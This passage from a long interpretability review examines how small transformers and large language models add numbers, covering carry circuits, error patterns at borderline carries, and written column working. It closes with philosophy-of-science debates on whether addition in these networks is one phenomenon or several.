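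Arora and colleagues found many neurons whose contributions depended on the tens digit, but their plots were noisier than those for the last digit. One of these neurons responds when the tens digit is 6, and its automatically written description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, US president for most of the 1960s. Like Haiku's "6 + 9" feature, this neuron evidently has uses outside arithmetic. Arora and colleagues suggest that the tens-digit neurons may track the approximate size of the sum rather than compute the digit itself.

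## Sums with carries: circuits for separate digits, and errors in large models

The sums in the last two sections mostly had answers that fit in one token. A longer answer takes several tokens, which a model normally writes from left to right, but carries move from right to left. For example, 44445 + 55555 is 100000, but 44444 + 55555 is 99999, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of both numbers. A model that writes only the answer has to work out any carry that reaches the first digit before it writes anything.

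### A one-layer network that checks three columns

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit was a separate token, and answers always had six digits, so 11111 + 22222 gave 033333. The network trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have done well on new ones by memorising answers.

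The error for each answer digit fell along its own curve during training, which suggests that the network learned the columns almost independently. Quirke and Barez divide the work in each column into three subtasks:

- *Base Add* adds the two digits and keeps the last digit of the result.
- *Make Carry 1* checks whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.
- *Make Sum 9* checks whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right will pass through to the left.

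For the thousands digit of the answer, one head does the Base Add for the thousands column. Another distinguishes whether the hundreds column produces a carry, a sum of 9, or neither. The third checks whether the tens column produces a carry. Their outputs have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each one. They did not test this, but they did ablate each head in turn. On questions without carries, ablating the Base Add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

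The procedure depends on the digit's position. The units digit needs only Base Add, and the tens digit also needs one carry check. The network learned the first two digits of the answer faster than the middle ones and seems to use a different procedure for them, but Quirke and Barez could not work out what that procedure is.

They were also surprised that the network started calculating only at the equals sign, although it had already received most of the digits. A one-layer network has to work this way because its attention reads only the embeddings of earlier tokens, so nothing it computes at one position can reach a later one, except through the digits it writes.

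The procedure for middle digits fails when a carry has to pass through more than one column that adds up to 9. In 44445 + 55555, the units column makes a carry and the other four columns each add up to 9. The network gets the hundreds digit right because it detects a 9 in the tens column and a carry from the units. For the thousands digit, it detects a 9 in the hundreds column but no carry made in the tens column, so it adds no carry and outputs 9. The pseudocode published by Quirke and Barez gives 099000 for the whole sum instead of 100000. The real network may output something else in the first two places, but Quirke and Barez confirmed that its error was high on chains of this kind.

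The pseudocode goes wrong whenever a column that makes a carry has two columns directly to its left whose digits each add up to 9. In a five-digit sum this can happen in three places, each with a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, for a total of 1.35% of random sums. A one-layer network the team later trained got 1.26% of its test questions wrong. If those questions were random, the carry chains that the pseudocode misses are enough to explain nearly all of the network's errors.

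### A second layer for carry chains

In a follow-up, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) found that the smallest transformer that could add almost perfectly had two layers and three heads. Giving a one-layer network four or five heads did not reduce its error. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same subtasks in their own one-layer network but concluded that one layer with more than three heads adds effectively. The two results may not conflict, because Qiu and colleagues tested on 10,000 random sums, few of which contain long chains of carries, and they too found noisy learning on sums where a carry passes through several columns.

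The two-layer network classifies each column as definitely making a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, possibly making one if they add up to 9, and definitely not making one if they add up to 8 or less. A second operation turns a possible carry into a definite one if the column to its right makes a carry. The table shows the steps for 44445 + 55555, with the digits from the one-layer pseudocode for comparison.

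| Column | Sum of digits | Carry, from this column alone | Carry, after chaining | Answer digit | One-layer pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | Definite | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | Possible | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | Possible | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | Possible | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| Ten-thousands | 9 | Possible | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| First digit of answer | – | – | – | 1 | 0 |

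The network does much of this while still reading the second number. When the hundreds digit of 55555 arrives, one head and the MLP classify the hundreds column as a possible carry, and they do the same for the tens column one token later. The units digit then produces a definite carry, which means the tens column carries too. At the equals sign, the network extends the carry chain through the thousands and ten-thousands columns and outputs 1. It then computes each remaining digit by adding the digits in that column and the carry it has already found.

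To support this account, Quirke and colleagues used principal component analysis, which in nine places separated the activations into clusters that matched the three carry classes. Ablation also showed which answer digits each component affects, and activation patching gave results consistent with the proposed role of every component they tested. As in the one-layer study, they only inferred from the MLP's inputs and outputs that it does the chaining.

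The tests ruled out two earlier hypotheses. In one, the network stored each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, and had every answer digit ready at the equals sign. In fact, the network was still adding digits one column at a time as it wrote the answer. For the hundreds digit, it also recalculates the carry from the tens column and uses the stored result only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that it learned the simple carry check early in training and added the chain later as a correction.

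The researchers trained seven two-layer networks on numbers of five, six or ten digits, with extra examples of long carry chains, and found the same algorithm in all of them. Six made no mistakes in a million test questions, and the other made two. The extra examples matter because a carry from the units passes through all four other columns in only about 1 in 22,000 random five-digit sums.

### Reusing the addition circuit for subtraction

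Quirke and colleagues then copied the weights of a trained addition network into a larger, untrained network, which they trained on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Like carries in addition, borrows in subtraction can pass through several columns, as in 100000 − 1, where a borrow passes through five. Subtraction can also give negative answers.

The larger network kept most of the components it received from the addition network. In one example, it started with 48, counting each head or MLP at each token position separately. After training, 42 of them contributed to addition, 40 to subtractions with a positive answer and 29 to subtractions with a negative one. Many now performed several functions. A component that used to add the two digits in a column now also computed their difference, and other heads read the operator and the sign of the answer. Quirke and colleagues think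 the MLP uses this information to select the right result, but they had not worked out how.

The old circuit had to change to be useful. When the researchers restored the original attention and MLP weights every 100 training steps, the network got 3,120 subtractions wrong in a million, while networks that were free to adapt got between zero and seven wrong. Copying the circuit was not necessary for accuracy, since a six-digit network trained on both tasks from scratch made one mistake in a million additions and none in a million subtractions. Copying mainly gave the researchers a starting point for interpretation. They still did not fully understand the subtraction algorithm, and parts of it were untidy. For example, if the first digit of the question was 8 or 9, the network favoured a positive answer before it had processed the second number.

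### Errors in frontier models

No one has traced a complete carry circuit in a large commercial model, but the models' wrong answers offer some clues. In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked several models to add two numbers and write only the answer, using 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made some mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually calculated the sum with a short program.

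The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Their makers have since released newer generations, so the figures describe those models and not the current limits of AI. The later studies in this section tested much smaller open models, so they do not update these figures.

Bie and colleagues could explain most of the errors in one of two ways. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. They counted an error as a misalignment if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 answers. In a *close carry* error, the first wrong digit is off by one. The column to its right, including any carry into it, either adds up to 9 and the model carries, or adds up to 10 and the model does not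 carry.

Together these accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Close carries accounted for most of Claude's errors, and misalignments for most of those by GPT-5 and Gemini.

Misalignment seems to be related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves one or two digits over unless the number's length is a multiple of three. It was more accurate when there were no leftover digits. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to use the same grouping, most often shifted a number by three places, while Gemini, which appears to use one digit per token, most often shifted it by one. Models with single-digit tokens had more misalignments overall, so long tokens are not the only cause, and tokens of uneven length may be the real difficulty.

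### Borderline carries as independent errors

For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a simple statistical model. Suppose a language model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others, and makes no other mistakes. The chance of a correct answer to a sum with n borderline carries is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of the columns in random sums are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If p, the chance of an error at each borderline column, is 1%, the model gets 86% of such sums right. If p is 5%, it gets only 46% right. Accuracy falls with length because longer sums have more borderline columns, even though no individual carry gets harder.

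To test whether the errors were independent, they took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and chose p for each model to match its overall error rate. The formula predicts how many borderline carries the model should get right before its first mistake. The predictions were often close to the actual counts, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline carry, so the errors are not perfectly independent.

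These patterns show where the models fail but only suggest how they add. Errors at borderline carries would fit a model that adds column by column and sometimes misjudges a carry. They would also fit a model that estimates the combined size of everything to the right without examining separate columns, because digits that sum to 9 or 10 put that estimate close to the point where a carry begins. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason at length before they reply, and their final answers don't show the steps they took.

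### How carries are arranged inside a digit's representation

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) reported evidence for such an estimate from inside a model. Wen and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes one digit per token, adds three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. They looked at the model's final layer just before it wrote each digit of the answer, whereas Levy and Geva had looked for the digits of the numbers a model reads.

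They flattened the activations into two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The points formed ten large groups, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each group contained separate strands for different carries. For example, a 3 from a column sum of 3 with no carry was in a different place from a 3 from a column sum of 2 and a carry of 1.

States with the same column sum also formed paths from one group to the next. For a column sum of 1, the path ran from the digit 1 (no carry) through 2 (a carry of 1) to 3 (a carry of 2). Correct answers clustered in the strands, while most wrong answers lay in the gaps between neighbouring digits. At the digit position the researchers examined most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one.

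Wen and colleagues explain these errors with a quantity they call the carry potential. It is the combined value of all the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. The proposal is that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of an error is

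Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers false ones.

The best fit had σ ≈ 0.05 and accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates. With that much noise, the formula predicts practically no errors at 1.5, about 2% at 1.1 and 35% at 1.02. The account also connects to the frontier models, because when two numbers are added, a column that sums to 9 or 10 puts Φ within 0.1 of the threshold. The close carries of Bie and colleagues therefore fall in the same narrow zone where Qwen's errors are concentrated.

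The pattern recurred in Qwen3-8B and in a small Gemma model. The estimated noise rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. The pattern did not carry over to multiplication. *Close enough?* (2026) found that when Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, 92.7% of its wrong tens digits differed from the right one by an even amount, so few were off by one.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses the carry information. In one, Wen and colleagues pushed activations along the line from "4 with a carry of 1" to "5 with a carry of 2". Activations near the boundary between the two groups switched digits after a small push, while those deep inside a group needed a larger one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same line also leads from the digit 4 to the digit 5, and in the final layer a push in that direction should change the output whether or not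 the direction represents a carry.

In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers trained one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry potential, then used both to correct digits that did not fit these readings. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter version with no tolerance for borderline cases, accuracy reached 96.0% when they supplied the true carry, but only 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum. The model therefore holds reliable information about the current column, but less reliable information about the carry.

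A noisy estimate is a different mechanism from the chain of definite and possible carries in the small two-layer networks. The chain easily distinguishes 44445 + 55555, where Φ for the first digit is exactly 1, from 44444 + 55555, where it is 0.99999. A noisy estimate would do little better than guess. Which mechanism a network uses may depend partly on how long it has trained. Wen and colleagues examined the Quirke team's addition networks and found continuous paths between digits and the same pattern of errors near thresholds in an incompletely trained network, but isolated groups of digits in a fully trained one.

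But sums with long carry chains are not always the hardest for a language model. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the open model Olmo-3-7B on sums of two numbers. Three versions of the model got between 96.8% and 100% right when a carry ran through every column, compared with 66% to 74% when the digits only looked likely to produce a long chain. The model may recognise some familiar chains, such as 9999 + 1, which appears in its training data. A fair test of the noise account would need long chains that don't form an obvious pattern.

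### Writing the columns out

People avoid the problem of distant carries by starting with the units. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains why this order is easier for a network too. If a column's digits add up to 9 and the answer digit already written below them is 0, a carry must have come in, so one must go out. If the written digit is 9, no carry came in, so none goes out. The network can therefore find the next carry by looking one column back, however long the chain of carries.

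A model trained on ordinary text does not automatically benefit from writing answers backwards. When Dalton asked Olmo to do this, accuracy fell from 86% to 57% in the final version of the model and from 82% to 23% in an earlier one, although the two formats were tested on different sums. Olmo did better when it wrote out its working step by step in words. On sums it finished in both formats, the final version was right 86.9% of the time when it gave only the answer and 93.1% when it showed its working. These figures exclude cases where it never stopped writing.

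Dalton used the written steps to study how the model handles carries. Linear probes on the internal states at the end of the question identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the earlier version of the model and 74% in the final one. Always choosing the more common value would have scored 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes scored 57% and 61%, little or no better than that baseline. Wen and colleagues reported 97% for carries in Qwen, but they read the carry at the digit where the model needed it and had thousands of examples. Dalton's probes had at most 192 training examples for states with 4,096 entries, so their scores may understate how well Olmo represents carries.

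Attempts to change a carry by editing the model's internal state mostly failed. Dalton chose pairs of sums in which swapping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Pushing the state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect. Swapping a learned part of the state gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in the earlier version and 12.5% in the final one. Pasting in the full states of eight tokens never gave the predicted answer. The carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than these methods changed.

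Interfering with the written text had a much clearer effect. Dalton found that blocking the model's attention to the step that added a carry did no more harm than blocking a random step, probably because the previous step also stated the carry. Blocking both steps reduced the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair reduced it only to 78.6%. Other digits also changed, so the damage went beyond the missing carry, but the model evidently relies on what it has written.

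Written working can even lead a model to give a wrong answer to a sum it would otherwise get right. Dalton tested two versions of Olmo on 100 sums of two or four digits. They got 99% and 98% right when asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy fell to around 20% when Dalton supplied the first two-thirds of a written solution, and recovered to between 89% and 96% with the complete solution. In ten cases, the written solution ended in a mistake on a sum that both versions could answer correctly without it. The earlier version repeated the mistake all ten times, and the final version did so seven times.

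Olmo can thus answer a short sum without writing any carries, but once carries are written, its answer depends heavily on them. This is good evidence that one model can have two procedures, and it fits the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which described the column method for a sum it had worked out another way. The two procedures may still share circuits. To write "6 + 9 = 15" as one line of a longer sum, a model has to add 6 and 9 internally, and it could use the same waves or lookup tables that produce its immediate answers. Researchers could check this by finding the neurons that add in a one-step sum and disabling them while the model writes out its columns.

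## Whether addition is one phenomenon or several

Researchers have found waves, averages, lookup tables, rough estimates and carry circuits in networks that add. These could be several ways of doing one thing or several different things, and the answer affects how hard language models will be to explain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that if small networks trained on the same sums can learn unrelated circuits, a large model may contain many such circuits for a single task. Philosophers of science have argued about similar cases for decades, mostly using examples from the brain.

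### Where the splits lie

Researchers have proposed divisions in four places, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Where the split lies | Cases | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Between trained networks | Clock and Pizza; one-layer and two-layer carry circuits | A consistent difference at the same step, across many networks of each kind |
| Between parallel paths in one network | Approximate size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Disrupting either path leaves the other working |
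| Between descriptions of one network | Waves and heuristics in open language models | An experiment for which the descriptions predict different results |
| Between tasks that share a name | Ordinary and modular sums; immediate answers and written columns | Different right answers, or different errors under different conditions |

Disrupting one path at a time can show that a single network contains two paths, but not that two networks use different algorithms. Comparing networks requires many training runs, since any two runs may differ by chance. Two descriptions of one network can both be true at different scales, so evidence for one does not count against the other. Tasks are the easiest to tell apart because they can be compared without examining a network. Ordinary and modular addition are different functions, since 9 + 5 is 14 in ordinary addition and 2 in addition modulo 12.

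Differences in wiring can be mistaken for differences in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open language models that were copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Some prompts used common tokens and others used rare ones. The circuits differed with token frequency, but the connections found only for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

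Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. The circuits in those networks differed in function as well as structure. A similar test for addition would extract one circuit from sums with carries and another from sums without them, then try each circuit on both kinds of sum.

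Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models probably share an algorithm. The score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

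Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups.

This test could give a misleading result for modular addition. It counts two states as similar if scaling and adding the values in one can reproduce the other, but scaling and adding waves of one frequency can't produce a wave of another. So two Clock networks with different frequencies would probably count as using different algorithms, unless the variants covered other frequencies too. Sun and Toneva accept that what counts as the same interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction.

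### One phenomenon with several realisations

The simplest way to treat addition as one phenomenon comes from the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes the thesis that many different physical kinds can realise a single psychological kind. Pain, for example, might be a brain state in a mammal and an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer. By the same reasoning, Clock and Pizza are two realisations of one phenomenon, addition modulo 59.

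*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) applies this idea to language models with about a billion weights. It compares them to vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, which all see but use different families of proteins to do it. "What is the circuit behind this capability?" is therefore a badly formed question when it covers several families of models. Researchers should instead ask what solutions exist and how they are related.

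Some philosophers reply that the supposed realisations are less varied than they look. The two 2025 papers on Clock and Pizza argue something similar about modular addition. If the papers are right, the two networks illustrate multiple realisation only in their weights and neurons, not in their algorithm.

Two mechanisms can realise the same phenomenon, but the idea of multiple realisation does not provide a test for when they do. Adding and multiplying also use different mechanisms, and nobody would call these two realisations of one phenomenon.

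### When a discovery about mechanisms splits a phenomenon

Other philosophers hold that mechanisms can show that a phenomenon was wrongly described. *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena* (Colaço 2020) attributes this view to several writers on mechanistic explanation, then argues against it. Two of these writers, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describe "feedback between phenomena and explanatory models" and say that researchers may have to reconstitute a phenomenon, or understand it in new terms, as they explain it. In their best-known example, from genetics, researchers first took a single gene to account for a visible trait of an organism. This failed because many genes contribute to most such traits, so researchers tried instead to explain the enzyme that a gene produces.

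Carl Craver and Lindley Darden distinguish phenomena by the mechanisms that produce them, and they describe two mistakes in doing so. A lumping error treats the products of different mechanisms as one phenomenon, and a splitting error treats the products of one mechanism as several. Correcting either error changes the description of the phenomenon.

The standard example is human memory. Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to control severe epilepsy. Afterwards, he could not form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the usual inference from such cases:

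1. Damage can disrupt memory for facts and events without disrupting memory for skills, and the reverse.
2. If damage can disrupt two things independently, they have separate mechanisms.
3. Each instance of a natural kind has only one realising mechanism.
4. Memory for facts and events and memory for skills are therefore different kinds.

Craver focuses on the third step, the rule against what the paper calls dissociable realisation. Dissociable realisation differs from multiple realisation, where a kind has different mechanisms in different instances. Clock and Pizza networks are separate instances, so the rule does not apply to them. It might apply to Haiku, which uses two paths for a single sum.

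The rule must have limits. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar reasoning to conclude that the self is an illusion. He cited, among other cases, a brain-damaged patient who could not recognise shapes by sight but could still put a letter through a slot, which suggests separate systems for recognising objects and for guiding the hand. Craver replies that the self, like a mouse or a heart, is an entity, and entities normally contain many independent mechanisms. The rule is more plausible for activities such as remembering. Addition is an activity, so Craver's reply does not exempt it from the rule.

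Craver gives a further condition that is more useful for addition. Before splitting a kind, researchers must also find differences in context, meaning what triggers each part and what it is used for, or in history, meaning how each part came about. A person's two kidneys can fail independently, but they do the same job, so nobody concludes there are two kinds of blood filtering. Craver also imagines two mechanisms that are both necessary for an activity and produce nothing intelligible alone. Independent disruption might not justify a split in that case either.

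### Haiku's two paths to a sum

In Haiku, researchers could disrupt either the last-digit path or the estimate while leaving the other mostly intact. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore divide one sum into two phenomena, estimating its size and finding its last digit.

Craver's extra condition is an obstacle to splitting addition in two, because the same prompt triggers both paths and both contribute to the same answer. The paths differ from the kidneys because they do different jobs, and from Craver's imagined pair because each gives an intelligible result, one an estimate near 92 and the other a final digit of 5. But neither path can produce 95 alone, so when the phenomenon is giving the exact sum, it makes most sense to count them as two parts of one mechanism.

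Each path can also be a phenomenon to explain in its own right. The last-digit path adds modulo 10, and the other path estimates the sum. Similarly, a biologist can treat the heartbeat as part of the circulation or as a phenomenon with its own mechanism.

Whether to describe these as two separate phenomena in Haiku depends on whether the model ever uses one path without the other. Researchers could ask it whether 36 + 59 is more than 80, which requires only an estimate, or whether the sum is odd, which requires only the last digit. If disrupting the estimate path harmed only answers to the first question, and disrupting the last-digit path harmed only answers to the second, the paths would have different uses, as the two kinds of memory do.

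The difference between Haiku's addition and its explanations of how it added is a closer parallel to the memory case. Asking for the sum triggers one activity, and asking about the method triggers the other. The model also seems to have learned the two skills in different ways, if Lindsey and colleagues are right. Selective disruption would complete the parallel, for example if an intervention changed the explanations but left the sums correct. Even without it, "Haiku can add" and "Haiku can describe addition" are better treated as two phenomena, because success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

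### Rejecting a description or suspending judgment

Colaço agrees that discoveries about mechanisms often come before a change in how scientists describe a phenomenon, but denies that they usually justify the change. The argument starts from what such a description contains. It lists the phenomenon's features and the conditions that bring it about or prevent it, but not the mechanism. From there, the argument runs as follows:

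1. Researchers should reject a description when the evidence conflicts with it, either because different features appear under the stated conditions or because the same features appear under other conditions.
2. Two mechanisms can start under the same conditions and produce the same features.
3. Finding two mechanisms therefore does not by itself conflict with a single description.
4. It also does not tell researchers what a better description would be.

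The discovery is still a reason to suspend judgment, because different mechanisms *might* respond to different causes or have different effects. For Colaço, suspending judgment means continuing to investigate without accepting or rejecting the description.

Colaço's main case is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells. In 1966, Terje Lømo produced it in anaesthetised rabbits by stimulating cells in the hippocampus. In 1973, researchers produced it in awake rabbits and extended the description to cover normal conditions. Nobody had yet proposed a mechanism, so an explanation could not have prompted the revision.

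By the 1980s, researchers had found that the effect in the hippocampus depends on a particular receptor, and that similar effects elsewhere in the brain did not always involve it. Many concluded that there were several phenomena only after comparing what triggered each effect and how strong it was, and later finding that stimulation that causes one form can prevent another. Researchers still dispute a different split, between early and late phases in the hippocampus, even though they agree on the main experimental results.

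One objection is that different mechanisms must by definition explain different phenomena. Colaço replies that this rule would defeat the purpose of describing phenomena, which is to predict and control what happens. Separating cases that have the same causes and effects helps with neither. Colaço accepts a mechanism as grounds for a new description only when researchers show independently that what starts the mechanism, or what it produces, conflicts with the existing description.

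The history of potentiation shows that scientists can work this way, but a single case is not enough to show that they always should. Colaço's argument also depends on a particular set of aims. If someone wants to predict how a network will behave on untested inputs, the mechanism may be the best evidence available. Suspending judgment could then mean using the old description for some inputs and not for others until someone has run the tests.

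### Sums that test the argument

The carry circuits follow Colaço's pattern closely. The one-layer transformer gets nearly all random sums right, so it seems to fit the description "adds five-digit numbers". Its mechanism gave researchers reason to suspect that sums with long carry chains would be an exception, and the high error on those sums justifies changing the description. The two-layer network handles long carry chains, so the two networks differ in their phenomena as well as their mechanisms.

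A test on a few hundred random sums would contain only a handful of these chains, and their errors might look like noise. Researchers still needed behavioural evidence, but they knew where to look for it because they had already found the mechanism.

Clock and Pizza are harder to separate. Both kinds of network give the right remainder for every pair, so a description of their answers alone fits both equally well. The Pizza formula gave researchers a reason to check whether the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. In the two published examples, it did for Pizza and mostly did not for Clock. These scores are also outputs, so a description that included them would distinguish the two kinds of network.

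That division does not always follow the mechanism. The network that Yip and colleagues studied averages points internally, but its complete scores look more like a Clock's. Anyone who had split the phenomenon on seeing the averaging would have predicted a difference that barely appears in the outputs. This supports Colaço's advice to treat a new mechanism as a reason to test whether the phenomenon should be split.

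Llama presents the opposite problem, since it uses one mechanism for several tasks, including plain sums and questions about months. These two are more accurately described as separate tasks that share an addition step, because their right answers are different and the model can get the sum right and the month wrong. Under Craver and Darden's rule, however, counting them as two phenomena could be a splitting error.

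### Journal dates and the boundary of addition

Haiku's lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume. As in the experiment on awake rabbits, researchers seem to have described a phenomenon under one set of conditions, here prompts with a plus sign, and then found it under another. If so, the description should be broadened to cover both.

The right year does not show that Haiku added anything, because it might have memorised the date. The best evidence of addition comes from inside the model, where swapping lookup-table features changed the predicted year as addition requires. This fits Colaço's exception, because the experiment shows that something other than an arithmetic question can start the mechanism.

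A behavioural test could also settle the matter. Researchers could invent a journal, tell the model the year of its first volume and ask for the years of later ones. The model could not have memorised those years, so correct answers would justify the wider description even to someone who distrusts features and attribution graphs.

A case should count as addition only if the output changes with two quantities in the way their sum does. The astronomical table in the Haiku study is a good candidate, because the end of an observation depends on both its start and its length. An active feature isn't enough, because a feature used in addition may also be active in text that involves no sum. The Llama neuron whose description mentions a US president may be an example.

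Explaining all these texts with one lookup table also has an advantage. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers do not usually treat shared internal components as a reason to prefer circuit explanations of related tasks. Perhaps they should, because an explanation of "6 + 9" that also predicts a year and a clock time has passed more tests than one that covers only arithmetic prompts.

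### New descriptions without new mechanisms

Scientists sometimes change a description because they want a better experiment. Kinesin, a protein with two heads, carries cargo inside cells by walking along a track. In 1989, researchers developed a way to study single molecules and suggested that kinesin walks "hand over hand", meaning that the heads work together and at least one is always attached. Experiments supported this for more than a decade, but several ways of walking fitted the description equally well.

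In 2002, researchers sorted the possible ways the molecule could walk by whether each would twist it, which they could measure. Their results pointed to an inchworm-like movement. Further experiments restored hand-over-hand walking in a revised, asymmetric form. This changed the meaning of "hand-over-hand", although the change did not depend on any discovery about how the molecule powers its steps.

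Bie and colleagues' study of long sums in frontier models is a similar case. Without access to the models' internal states, they counted borderline carries and shifted digits. This gave a more specific description of when the models fail than the obvious one, that accuracy falls as numbers get longer. Williams and colleagues likewise note that investigating behaviour can reveal new things to explain and further aspects of known ones.

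A description can also become more general. Kronfeldner (2015), in *Reconstituting phenomena*, calls phenomena "moving targets" and distinguishes between moving down to the parts of a phenomenon and moving up to a more abstract one. Genes alone cannot explain one person's height, but they can help to explain average differences in height between groups. Researchers who train hundreds of networks make a comparable move when they ask why averaging points is more common when attention is fixed, rather than why one network does it. This difference in frequency is a phenomenon of a population of networks and has causes in their design.

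Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, offers another way to describe what these researchers are studying. Feest reserves "phenomenon" for a specific regularity, such as people's ability to remember more items when they group them into chunks, and calls working memory as a whole an "object of research", a cluster of phenomena whose boundaries are still unclear. To count how many items working memory holds, psychologists first have to decide what counts as one item, and they disagree about how to identify a chunk.

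Adding every pair of numbers correctly modulo 113 is one clearly defined phenomenon. Addition in a language model is closer to an object of research. It includes exact short sums, errors of exactly ten, failures at borderline carries, written columns and perhaps journal dates. The mathematical function is exact in both cases, but researchers do not yet know how these behaviours of a language model are related.

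### How finely to divide mechanisms

Even a rule that split phenomena strictly by mechanism would need a way to count mechanisms. Craver argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention is unavoidable in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. He wrote that "there is no objectively appropriate degree of abstraction for typing mechanisms".

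Two interpretability papers from 2026 count similar findings in opposite ways. When circuits do the same job with different wiring, Makou and colleagues describe them as one mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also reports circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour equally well while sharing few components, but calls them a space of competing mechanisms. Part of this disagreement is about what "mechanism" means, which further experiments would not resolve.

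Whether Clock and Pizza count as one mechanism or two depends on a similar choice of how finely to describe them. McCracken and colleagues observe that claims of universality may refer to features, the roles of neurons, circuits or algorithms, and that researchers rarely say which. Networks that add with waves are similar in their general template but differ considerably in their individual frequencies. Craver (2015), in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, writes that how finely scientists divide a mechanism depends partly on their techniques, their background assumptions and how they describe the phenomenon. For example, Haiku's features depend partly on the transcoder that produced them.

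Which question to ask depends on one's interests, but the evidence still determines which division best answers it. Someone who wants to predict which pairs are hardest for a network should separate networks that merge their inputs into a disc from those that keep them apart on a torus, because opposite numbers are hard only for the first kind. The distinction makes no difference for predicting which answer the network gives.

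In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to first say precisely what they want to explain, then treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test, and then look for what stays the same when the conditions or the starting weights change. In the small addition networks, the frequencies vary from run to run but the use of circles persists, so an explanation that depended on frequency 14 would be too specific to generalize beyond one network.

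### When many explanations fit one network

Counting a network's mechanisms would be hopeless if it had thousands of equally good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that many for single networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first example computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is addition modulo 2, since 1 + 1 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2.

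Even this function has several algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues searched for such algorithms in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They used both of the main strategies in interpretability:

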